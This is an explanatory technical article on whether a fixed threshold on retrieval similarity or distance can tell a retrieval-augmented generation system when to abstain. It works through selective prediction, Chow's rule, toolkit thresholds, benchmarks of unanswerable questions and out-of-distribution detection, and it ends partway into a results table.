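# Retrieval distance as a signal for abstention, and why a single threshold fails

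## How retrieval systems measure closeness and decide to abstain

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of document passages, called its corpus, for those that look related to a question. It gives these passages to a language model along with the question, so that the model can answer from them and not only from what it learned in training.

No corpus contains the answer to every question, and a language model given unhelpful passages may still write a fluent answer. Designers therefore want a retrieval system to abstain sometimes, either by declining to answer or by replying that it doesn't know. Many use a score that the search already computes, which measures how close the question is to the nearest passage. The system abstains whenever this closeness falls below a fixed threshold, a check that takes only a line or two of code. Whether this works depends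 on what the search measures and what a good decision to abstain requires.

### One question, from splitting to answer

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax questions simple enough to follow from end to end. Suppose an analyst asks it who counts as a California resident for income tax.

A retrieval system does most of its work before the question arrives. Shanivendra took 298 documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York and split them into 10,491 passages, cutting at section headings and page breaks where possible. Neighbouring passages overlap a little, so a definition that spans a cut is more likely to appear whole in one of them. Because the next stage reads only text, the software turns each table row into a sentence that repeats the column headings.

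The next stage is an embedding model, here bge-large-en-v1.5. It turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Developers train these models to place related texts near each other.

The same model embeds the analyst's question, and the FAISS search library compares the question's point with all 10,491 passage points. The search returns the k closest passages, ordered from most to least similar, with scores s1, s2, ..., sk. The first score, s1, is the top score. Shanivendra's search is exact, but systems with very large collections often use approximate search, which checks only part of the collection and may miss the nearest passage.

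The system then gives the top passages to a language model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and instructs it to use only those passages and to cite a document, page range and passage in every paragraph. A separate check rejects any answer without a properly formatted citation and makes the model try again. If repeated attempts fail, the system abstains.

Suppose the analyst asks about residency in Oregon. The corpus holds nothing from Oregon, but the search cannot return an empty list. It sorts the passages by closeness and returns the first k, which will probably be about residency in California and New York. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in an assistant that records conversations for people with memory loss and later answers questions about them. If a user asks what the family decided about the lease, and no such conversation took place, every search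 method still returns its best candidates, because "ranking functions are not designed to return nothing". *REMORA* counts any result returned for such a question as a false positive, and deliberately includes 70 of these questions among its 250 test queries.

As built, REMORA has no minimum score. Instead, its language model is instructed to report that the memory is unavailable if the retrieved records do not contain the answer. Jawaid and colleagues consider this weaker than a score threshold, which is the first change they would make, because the decision to abstain would then no longer depend on the model that writes the answers. The threshold would have to apply to a record's similarity to the question, not to the merged score. REMORA merges several ranked lists by position alone, so the top record in the semantic list gets 1/61 of a point from that list whether its similarity is 0.9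 or 0.2.

### Similarity and distance for unit vectors

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question embedding q and a passage embedding p it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The other common measure is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance ‖q − p‖ between the two points.

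Many systems, Shanivendra's among them, first scale every embedding to length 1. The two measures then carry the same information. Expanding the square of the distance gives

‖q − p‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖² − 2(q · p) = 2 − 2 cos(q, p)

because both lengths are 1 and the dot product is then the cosine itself. Two dimensions are enough to check it. Take q = (1, 0) and p = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.80. The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, so the distance is about 0.63.

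A system that refuses when the top score is below 0.80 therefore makes the same decisions as one that refuses when the retrieval distance, the distance to the nearest passage, is above 0.63. Both systems also rank passages identically, because distance always falls as the cosine rises. Switching from one measure to the other doesn't change the quality of the signal.

The equivalence fails for embeddings of unequal length. Tripling the length of p, to (2.4, 1.8), leaves the cosine at 0.80 but increases the distance from 0.63 to about 2.28.

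### Abstention as selective prediction

Machine-learning researchers had a framework for abstention, called selective prediction, well before anyone built RAG systems. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on neural networks with a built-in option to decline, credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the model that most later work uses. The model is a pair of functions (f, g), where f gives an answer to an input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system should release that answer and 0 if it should abstain. In practice, g nearly always compares a confidence score with a threshold τ, and the system answers if the score reaches τ. A RAG system that thresholds on closeness uses the top score s1 as its confidence score.

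Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Coverage and selective risk measure such a system's performance. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, which is the average of g(x). Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it equals the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage. Because abstentions do not count as errors, a system could reach a selective risk of zero by answering one easy question and refusing the rest, so the two figures should be reported together.

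The table lists ten invented queries in order of top score to show how coverage and selective risk change with the threshold. Each row gives both values for a threshold set exactly at that row's score, so the system answers that query and every one above it.

| Query | Top score s1 | Answer if given | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| B | 0.81 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
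| C | 0.78 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 = 33% |
| D | 0.74 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| E | 0.71 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| F | 0.66 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| G | 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| H | 0.57 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| I | 0.52 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| J | 0.44 | wrong | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows every combination of risk and coverage this confidence score allows. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve: set the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. A designer who can tolerate errors in 20% of answers would set the threshold at 0.66 here, and the system would answer six queries in ten.

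A stricter threshold is not always safer. Raising the threshold from 0.66 to 0.78 halves the coverage and doubles the selective risk, from 17% to 33%, because query C has a high score but a wrong answer. With only ten queries, this could be chance, but the same result across thousands would show that high scores are less trustworthy than they look.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table's six successes and four failures form 24 pairs. A and B each outscore all four failures (8 pairs), D, E and F each outscore three (9 pairs), and H outscores two, which gives 19 of 24 pairs and an AUROC of 0.79.

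AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the system squared every score in the table, the AUROC would still be 0.79, but the threshold of 0.66 would have to become 0.44 to have the same effect. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that the score separates successes from failures, but it doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

The figure also depends on what counts as a success. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) uses AUROC to test retrieval scores as signals for abstention, and counts a retrieval as successful if at least one of the k retrieved documents is relevant. This differs from whether the final answer is correct, because the model can misread a good passage, or answer correctly from its training when the search finds nothing useful.

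### Chow's rule

Coverage and selective risk describe a policy without settling which policy is best. For that one needs costs. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention c, somewhere between the two. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and abstaining has a certain cost of c. Answering is therefore the better choice when 1 − p is at most c, or

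answer only if p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 in a study of the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. At exactly p = 1 − c, the two choices have the same expected loss, and authors differ on how to break the tie. If an abstention is a fifth as bad as a mistake, c is 0.2 and the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

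For the ten queries, the best threshold depends on c, the penalty for each refusal. With c = 0.2, the threshold in the table with the lowest total penalty is 0.81. The system answers A and B correctly and refuses the other eight queries, for a total of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. A threshold of 0.66 leads to one mistake and four refusals, for a total of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. With c = 0.4, the total for 0.81 rises to 3.2, and 0.66 has the lowest total in the table, 2.6. A tax office and a film-recommendation service could therefore have good reason to choose different thresholds, even with the same search engine and the same scores.

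Refusing to answer can also do more harm for one query than for another in the same system. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines the cost of abstaining as c(x), a function of the input, so the required probability becomes 1 − c(x).

To apply the rule, a system only needs to know whether the probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system needs to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, but not whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A similarity score can therefore be used even though it is not a probability. A top score of 0.80 need not mean an 80% chance of being right, as long as the score crosses the chosen threshold at the point where the probability of being right crosses 1 − c.

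### Fixed cut-offs in current systems

Shanivendra's tax system refuses this way, replying that the available evidence is insufficient when the top score is below a "predefined threshold". Shanivendra does not give the threshold's value, but reports that the top score exceeded 0.55 for most answerable queries, and that lower scores came mainly from ambiguous questions, questions outside the corpus and questions that required combining rules from several jurisdictions.

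The reported results are good, but they come from only 55 queries, all on tax guidance. 88% of abstention decisions were correct, and 1.8% of claims appeared without evidence. The 88% covers abstaining when the corpus held no information, so it leaves out the opposite error of refusing a question that the corpus does answer. The phrase "most answerable queries" implies that some answerable queries scored at or below 0.55. Shanivendra describes a clear separation between high-scoring and low-scoring cases but doesn't report an AUROC or a risk-coverage curve, either of which would show how clear it was. The low rate of unsupported claims can't be credited to the threshold alone, because the citation check was also applied to those answers.

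LangChain, a toolkit that many developers start from when building applications on language models, offers the same kind of cut-off as an option. Its *as_retriever* function connects a store of embeddings to the rest of an application. According to the current reference, the default search has no threshold and returns the four closest passages. A developer who wants a threshold selects the search type "similarity_score_threshold" and supplies a number, which is 0.8 in the documentation's example.

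The similarity needed to pass a relevance threshold of 0.8 can depend on which distance the store reports. The LangChain source code (version 0.3) contains helper functions that convert distances to relevance scores, nominally between 0 and 1, using a different formula for each distance. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, becomes 1 − d, which is the cosine similarity again. Euclidean distance becomes 1 − d/√2. For a question and a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.80, the first formula gives 0.80 and the second gives about 0.55. A threshold of 0.8 therefore admits passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 under the first formula, but at least 0.96 under the second. Although the two distances are mathematically equivalent, a developer who copies a threshold from a cosine configuration to a Euclidean one gets a far stricter system. According to comments in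 the code, the right conversion depends on the store's metric and the scale of the embeddings, and many embedding models do not produce unit-length vectors.

LlamaIndex, another widely used toolkit, filters passages after the search and before they reach the language model. Its guide *Node Postprocessor Modules* shows a component, SimilarityPostprocessor, that removes passages scoring below a cutoff, which is 0.7 in the example. The default cutoff in the code is 0.0, which with cosine similarity removes only passages with negative scores. The component applies the same cutoff to every passage for every query, whatever value the developer sets.

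Both filters check each passage separately, and neither refuses to answer by itself. If the top-scoring passage misses the cut-off, all the others do too, and the list comes back empty. LangChain then logs a warning and returns the empty list, and the developer has to decide what the user sees. An application that answers "I don't know" to an empty list abstains based on the top score, even if its developer doesn't think of it that way. Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* describes a comparable option, with thresholds for both keyword and embedding search that the service applies after it has retrieved the documents.

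LlamaIndex recommends its filter with some qualifications. Its *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* lists a relevance threshold among the fixes for answers built on passages that look relevant but are not. It also lists high similarity scores on irrelevant passages as a symptom of that problem, and a threshold helps least in that case. Elsewhere it describes systems in which relevant and irrelevant passages have tightly clustered scores, and it advises developers to test on labelled queries and adjust their thresholds before they deploy. This advice is sensible if a good threshold exists.

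### The assumption behind a single threshold

Holdcroft and colleagues, who cite LangChain and LlamaIndex as examples of the practice, point out that it assumes scores are comparable across queries. In terms of Chow's rule, a given top score must correspond to the same chance of success for every query. If a score of 0.70 corresponds to an 80% chance of a right answer for a question about filing deadlines, it must do the same for a question that compares residency rules in two states. The chance must also rise with the score. If both conditions hold and the cost of abstaining, c, is the same for every query, a designer can set the threshold once, at the score where the chance of success reaches 1 − c, and do as well as any rule based on the top score.

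The assumption can fail in two ways, with different consequences. Suppose again that c is 0.2, and that deadline questions reach an 80% chance of success at a score of 0.60, while comparisons between states reach it only at 0.75. The score is informative for both types. But a threshold of 0.60 makes the system answer comparisons that it will often get wrong, and a threshold of 0.75 makes it refuse deadline questions that it would have answered well. Any threshold in between causes some of both errors. Separate thresholds for the two types would solve the problem.

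Suppose instead that for some type of question the chance of success is 50% whether the score is 0.60 or 0.85. The AUROC for that type is then about 0.5, because the score doesn't help predict whether the answer will be right. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage but leaves the selective risk at 50%, and no other threshold will reduce it.

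## Reasons for not knowing, and which of them distance can detect

Whether a threshold on the top score can work depends on why the system should abstain. Suppose the corpus is the manual for a fictional washing machine, the Model 300, split into passages on installation, programmes, detergent, cleaning and error codes. The table lists questions that go wrong in different ways, with the top score expected for each given how embedding models arrange texts.

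| Question | What goes wrong | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
| When is my tax return due? | The subject is outside the corpus | Low |
| How loud is the spin cycle? | The manual gives no noise figure | High |
| How fast does the Model 400 spin? | The manual covers only the older machine | High |
| How long does the steam programme take? | The machine has no steam programme | High |
| How long does it take? | The question is too vague | Uninformative |
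| Why is there water left in the drum? | The answer is in the manual, but the search misses it | Uninformative |
| How many kilos can I wash on the programme for down jackets? | The answer needs two passages, and the search returns one | High |
| How much cotton can I wash at once? | One passage gives 8 kg and another 7 kg | High |
| How long does the wool programme take? | The model reads the wrong row of the right table | High |

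Only the tax question should reliably get a low score, because its embedding is far from those of all the passages about washing. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike some reference data, rely on the same effect. The designer still has to determine what counts as low for this embedding model and this manual.

### When the answer is not in the manual

Many passages cover the subject of the noise question. A passage on spinning gets almost the same embedding with or without a figure in decibels, so the missing figure barely affects the score. The question about the Model 400 is worse, because the passage on spin speeds matches it except for one digit and contains a plausible number for the language model to repeat.

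The steam question and the Model 400 question may get equally high scores, but they call for different replies. The manual lists every programme on the Model 300, so the system can correct the user by saying that this machine has no steam programme. The manual isn't evidence of what the manufacturer released later, so a system that says no Model 400 exists has made that up.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested for this mistake with the wiki of the video game Minecraft. Its corpus stops at 31 March 2025, and 300 of its 1,000 questions concern things the wiki documented only later. One asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so they are very close to the question but don't answer it. The language model Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied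 that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, when the right answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial. It made up 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions across 40 combinations of model and settings with a single round of retrieval.

Vague questions are harder to identify from distance. "How long does it take?" could refer to a wash, an installation or a cleaning cycle, and might be moderately close to passages on all three. The score doesn't show that several answers fit, and the useful response is to ask the user which one they mean.

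### When the answer is in the manual

Suppose the manual covers water left in the drum under the heading "Cleaning the pump filter", but the search ranks a passage about the drum's water level above it. The top score then measures how close the wrong passage is to the question. That score may be high or low, and neither value shows whether the search missed a better passage.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* with a question about which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, and a similar table for other periods scores 0.89. They built a benchmark of 209 queries in which each answerable table has near-identical siblings that lack the answer. The best embedding model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of queries, but the right table first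 for only 18.2%. These tables are deliberately confusable, so retrieval should work better on ordinary collections. In the Minecraft benchmark, the search's top five results missed the target passage for 9.0% of the answerable questions.

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) sorts failures by cause on a much smaller test of 51 questions about a document. With embedding search alone, the needed evidence never reached the language model in 13 cases. In another 11, the system abstained although the document contained the answer, and in 14 it gave an unsupported answer. It also answered four of the five questions whose answers were not in the document.

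Passages can also be on the right subject without answering the question. *SURE-RAG* (2026) lists four ways this can happen, which are missing steps in a chain of facts, partial evidence, passages that mention the right thing but not the needed relation, and unresolved conflict. The down-jacket question needs one passage that names the programme and another that gives its weight limit, but finding the first is enough for a high score. *CLADE* (2026) studies a subtler gap, in which the passage names a family but not the specific item. For example, the manual might recommend "a delicates programme" for down jackets when the machine has three.

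Contradictory passages don't lower the score either, since each can match the question closely. Language models also abstain less often when a passage supports a wrong answer than when the answer is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave small models the same questions with different passages and explicitly told them to abstain when necessary. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the answer was missing, but 13.6% to 74.3% of the time when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.

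Finally, a model can fail even when the search finds the answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to questions it could not answer from memory. It answered 49.9% of the questions correctly. Since the passages contained the answer in every case, no measure of distance between question and passage could have separated the correct responses from the incorrect ones by detecting a missing answer.

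### Six kinds of unanswerable request

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the same reasons. It presents UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates six categories of unanswerable requests for any corpus and grades a system's replies. The table matches each category to an invented example for the washing-machine manual. The percentages are real results and show the share of acceptable replies from two language models on a Wikipedia corpus built for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

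| Category | Example for the manual | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | How long does it take? | 17% | 30% |
| False presupposition | How long does the steam programme take? | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | How many rinses turn purple into Tuesday? | 46% | 79% |
| Modality-limited (needs an unsupported format) | Play me the error alarm. | 32% | 88% |
| Safety-concerned | How do I run it with the door lock disabled? | 58% | 76% |
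| Out-of-database | How fast does the Model 400 spin? | 81% | 95% |

For the first five categories, the tool picks a random passage and asks a language model to write a request that fits the category's definition, with an explanation. The language model then checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the tool extracts key phrases from the corpus, searches recent news for related articles and turns each article into a question and answer. It then retrieves the six most similar passages from the corpus and tries to answer the question from them. If its answer doesn't match the article's, the question counts as unanswerable.

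Three of the authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two corpora and found that 92% fitted their category. However, when checking out-of-database requests, the tool can label an answerable question unanswerable if the search misses a passage that contains the answer.

UAEval4RAG has two main metrics for these requests, both graded by a language model. The unanswered ratio is the share of requests that the system declines, with the same definition of declining for all categories. The acceptable ratio is the share of responses that are acceptable for the request's category. For example, a system may ask for clarification of a vague request, but if asked for a photograph, it must explain that it can't supply one. Peng and colleagues also combine the acceptable ratio with the share of ordinary questions answered correctly, weighted 0.3 and 0.7, so that a system can't score well by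 refusing everything.

No setup was best on every corpus among the 27 tested combinations of embedding model, search method, reranker (a second model that reorders the results) and query rewriting. On TriviaQA, a setup using plain embedding search with OpenAI's embeddings answered 88.4% of ordinary questions correctly, tied for the highest score, but gave acceptable replies to only 49.0% of unanswerable ones.

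Changing the instructions to the language model had a larger effect. One set of instructions raised the share of acceptable replies on TriviaQA from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing the share of correct answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the strictest instructions raised acceptable replies from 61.7% to 88.0%, but correct answers fell from 49.0% to 16.0%.

None of this measures the top score directly, because Peng and colleagues varied the search, the model and the instructions, but not a similarity threshold. They avoided requests unrelated to the corpus, since a system can reject those by finding nothing relevant. Their requests started from the corpus's own passages or key phrases, so most should lie close to it, where a similarity threshold is least likely to reject them.

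### A threshold tested on 175 questions

Mohammadian and Nemati varied the threshold in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG*. Their corpus was the seven Harry Potter novels, split into passages of about 1,000 characters and embedded with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They asked 100 questions that the books should answer, 50 unrelated general-knowledge questions, and 25 "adjacent" questions about matters such as the films and their actors. The adjacent questions are like asking the manual about the Model 400.

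A guardrail rejected any question whose closest passages were too distant. The threshold appears to be a maximum distance, since raising it let more questions through. The table shows four settings from strictest to loosest. Mohammadian and Nemati pool rejections for the 75 questions outside the books, so the splits in the first three rows are reconstructed from the pooled figures and the number of adjacent questions answered.

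| Book questions accepted | Adjacent questions accepted | Unrelated questions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | about 16% | about 0% |
| 55% | about 28% | about 0% |
| 67% | about 64% | about 0% |
| 82% | 76% | 14% |

Joining these points gives an AUROC of roughly 0.89 for separating book questions from unrelated ones and 0.61 for separating them from adjacent ones. Distance was a good signal of a question's subject but a weak signal of whether the books held the answer. At the loosest setting, the guardrail refused 86% of unrelated questions but only 24% of adjacent ones, slightly more than the 18% of book questions it refused by mistake.

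The language model could still decline the adjacent questions that got through. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters declined 12% of all adjacent questions and answered 64%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters declined 41% and answered 35%, but also declined 16% of the book questions, compared with 1% for the smaller model. Stricter instructions raised the smaller model's refusals of adjacent questions only from 12% to about 15%.

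Mohammadian and Nemati conclude that no threshold reliably separates related questions from answerable ones, but one of their own results contradicts this. In their first configuration, the guardrail accepted 96% of book questions and rejected 84% of adjacent questions and every unrelated one. The result disappeared after they changed settings that apply only once a question has passed the guardrail. They suspect that an unrecorded rebuild of the database caused the change but could not confirm it.

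The later settings had better records and deserve more weight, but the study is still modest evidence. Each adjacent question counts for four percentage points, and a stronger embedding model might separate the groups better. The tiny language models limit what the study can show about refusals after the guardrail, but they don't affect the guardrail's own decisions.

### What the model already knows

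The reasons to abstain so far have been faults in the question, the corpus, the search or the reading. But a language model can also answer from its training. If a user asks what temperature kills dust mites, the manual may have nothing on it and the model may correctly answer 60 °C. The designer must decide whether the system should give that answer. Shanivendra's tax system must use only the retrieved passages, so it should decline when they don't contain the answer, whereas a general assistant might reasonably reply from training.

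Sun and colleagues take the more permissive view and divide questions into four quadrants. A question lies within the model's knowledge if the model, asked several times without any passages, gives the right answer more often than a set rate. It lies within the retrieved knowledge if at least one retrieved passage contains the answer. The system's knowledge is the union of the two:

K(system) = K(model) ∪ K(retrieved)

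The system should answer anything inside this union and abstain on everything else. Adding up the test questions from three datasets for Llama 2 7B, with three passages retrieved from Wikipedia for each question, gives these counts:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 2,631 (15.5%) | 1,225 (7.2%) |
| Model does not know it | 7,398 (43.6%) | 5,701 (33.6%) |

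Under this policy, the system should abstain only on questions in the bottom-right quadrant. A system that can answer only from its passages should also decline the 1,225 questions in the top right, even though the model could have answered them.

Replacing the language model changes which questions fall in the neither-knows quadrant. On TriviaQA, the quadrant held 3,588 questions for Llama 2 7B but only 2,652 for the larger Llama 2 13B. The top retrieval score does not change, because it depends only on the question, the corpus and the embedding model. A threshold tuned for one language model may therefore cause too many refusals when used with another.

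Sun and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected replies to train models to answer or abstain according to these quadrants. When neither source holds the answer, the preferred reply is "I don't know", and the rejected replies include the right answer. They reasoned that rewarding an unsupported right answer may teach the model to guess. Before this training, a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to cope with noisy passages never abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 65.0% of the questions that neither source could answer, but its share of right answers fell from 61.7% to 52.8% on questions where the passages held the answer and the model could not answer without them.

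Models give correct answers without supporting evidence often enough to distort a test. Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 120B their 300 unanswerable Minecraft questions without giving it any passages. Its training data ended before the wiki documented any of the new items, yet it scored 19.8% for accuracy, apparently by guessing that new items would behave like old ones. A test that scores only final answers would count those guesses as successes.

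### Four properties that can come apart

A question and the system's response to it have four properties that are easy to run together:

- **Closeness to the corpus** is how near the question lies to its nearest passage, which the top score measures.
- **Presence of the answer** means that the corpus states the answer or that the answer follows from it.
- **Retrieval success** means that the returned list contains the passage or passages needed.
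- **Correctness** means that the system's final answer is right.

A search can only return what the corpus contains, so successful retrieval guarantees presence. This is the only case in which one of these properties guarantees another. The Model 400 question is close to the manual, but the manual doesn't contain the answer. A user who describes a fault in unusual words may be far from a passage that does contain the answer. Retrieval succeeds for the wool-programme question, but the final answer is still wrong. The dust-mite question gets a right answer without a successful retrieval.

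The corpus contains the answers to all 700 answerable questions in the Minecraft benchmark, but the search sometimes missed the target passage, and models sometimes answered incorrectly even when the search returned it. The search returned the target passage for 91.0% of the questions, and accuracy averaged 68.5% across the 40 combinations of model and settings. Without retrieval, the average was 24.3%.

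Distance may therefore have a good AUROC for retrieval success but not for presence or correctness. Holdcroft and colleagues test retrieval success, UAEval4RAG mainly labels presence, and Chow's rule depends on correctness. In Mohammadian and Nemati's Harry Potter study, the loosest guardrail accepted 82% of the book questions and the smaller model answered 81%, but human evaluation found that only 17% of the 100 were answered correctly.

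## Distance as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

The Harry Potter guardrail measured only distance, and it separated questions about the books from unrelated questions fairly well. Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection have studied this use of distance for years, mostly with images, and their work is the best evidence for using a distance threshold.

An OOD detector compares each new input with reference data, usually a classifier's training set. The classifier needs this check because it can only choose among the classes it has learned. A network that sorts photographs into cats, trucks and aeroplanes will put a photograph of a dog into one of the three, sometimes with high confidence, unless a detector flags it first. Below, familiar inputs are those from the same source as the reference data, and all others are unfamiliar.

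Distance-based detectors usually use the image embedding from the network's second-to-last layer. The last layer turns that embedding into a score for each class.

### Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examine a detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, and it gives more weight to directions in which the classes vary little. The procedure has four steps:

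1. Average the embeddings of the training images in each class c, which gives the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from every training embedding and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains. It records how much embeddings vary in each direction around their class means, pooled over all classes.
3. For a new input with embedding z, compute d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value.
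4. Reject the input if that value exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the detector treats (0, 2) as far more unusual.

The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate both assumptions. Embedding lengths vary much more than they would in Gaussian clouds, and in some networks the detector treats images with short embeddings as familiar regardless of their content. Plain single-colour images often have short embeddings, so the detector can miss inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

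To remedy this, they scale every embedding to length 1 before step 1. They measured the effect with the false acceptance rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. Scaling reduced the average rate from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 networks, with ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) as the reference data.

The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, encountered this problem with chatbots, which sort users' requests into known intents and should notice a request that fits none of them. With five examples per intent, they had 60 embeddings of 768 numbers each. A covariance matrix estimated from so few points has no inverse, and the usual workaround gave an AUROC of 0.85.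 Computing the matrix from about 30,000 requests, with the network unchanged, raised the AUROC to 0.99. A standard correction for small samples gave an AUROC of 0.94 without the extra data.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption about the shape of the classes. Their detector stores the training embeddings themselves:

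1. Embed every training image and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Embed the new image and scale it in the same way.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k.
4. Accept the image if r_k is at or below a threshold, chosen so that 95% of familiar images pass.

Choosing the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. The best k depends on the size of the reference set. The value used was 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet.

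Scaling the embeddings matters here too. On ImageNet, it lowered the false acceptance rate by about 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling, the embeddings of familiar images can be far apart just because they are far from the origin.

A RAG system that applies a threshold to the top score runs almost the same procedure, with passages in place of training images and k = 1. The main difference is that developers often set the threshold in step 4 without checking what share of good questions passes.

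### Distance as an estimate of density

The distance to the k-th neighbour is informative because it estimates how densely the familiar data lie around a point. Consider the smallest ball around z that contains k of the n stored embeddings. It holds about k/n of the familiar data. Embeddings of length 1 with m coordinates lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the size of the ball is proportional to r_k raised to the power m − 1. Dividing the share of the data by the size of the ball gives the estimated density:

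p̂_in(z) = k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

where c is a constant. The estimate falls as the distance rises, so a maximum distance is the same thing as a minimum density. In the CIFAR-10 network m is 512, and a distance only 1% greater lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 160.

The estimate approaches the true density as the reference set grows, but very slowly in so many dimensions. The error bound includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which must be near zero for the bound to give much assurance but is about 0.99 for these values of k, n and m. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

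Density is still not quite what a detector needs, which is the probability that an input is familiar. If a share ε of all inputs is unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

P(familiar | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)]

where p_out is the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows p_out in advance. Sun, Ming and colleagues assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar data are sparse, and that none fall where familiar data are dense. In the sparse region p_out is then a constant, and the probability depends only on p_in, which depends only on r_k. From this they prove that a suitable threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as the best possible rule would with the estimated densities.

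The theorem thus says that distance is the right measure if unfamiliar inputs stay away from familiar ones. It cannot show that they do.

### Near and far cases

In 2022, Sun, Ming and colleagues showed how much nearest-neighbour detection depends on training. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its false acceptance rate averaged 29.15% over five unfamiliar sources, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Mahalanobis distance averaged 37.94% on the same network, although it did better on three of the five sources. Contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, reduced the nearest-neighbour average to 11.07%.

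The same contrastively trained network accepted 38.83% of images from CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same size and style as CIFAR-10's but belong to other classes. Researchers call this a near case because the unfamiliar images differ from the reference data only in subject. House numbers are a far case because they differ in both subject and general appearance.

Later methods have reduced the errors, but near cases are usually still harder than far ones. For ImageNet, the OpenOOD benchmark treats the test sets NINCO and SSB-hard as near and three others as far. Two 2026 papers, *TINS* and *AOE*, also report near and far results separately. *TINS* goes beyond plain distance by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with labels for things outside the familiar classes. *AOE* trains the classifier with sample outliers. The table gives false acceptance rates.

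| Reference data | Method | Far cases | Near cases |
|---|---|---|---|
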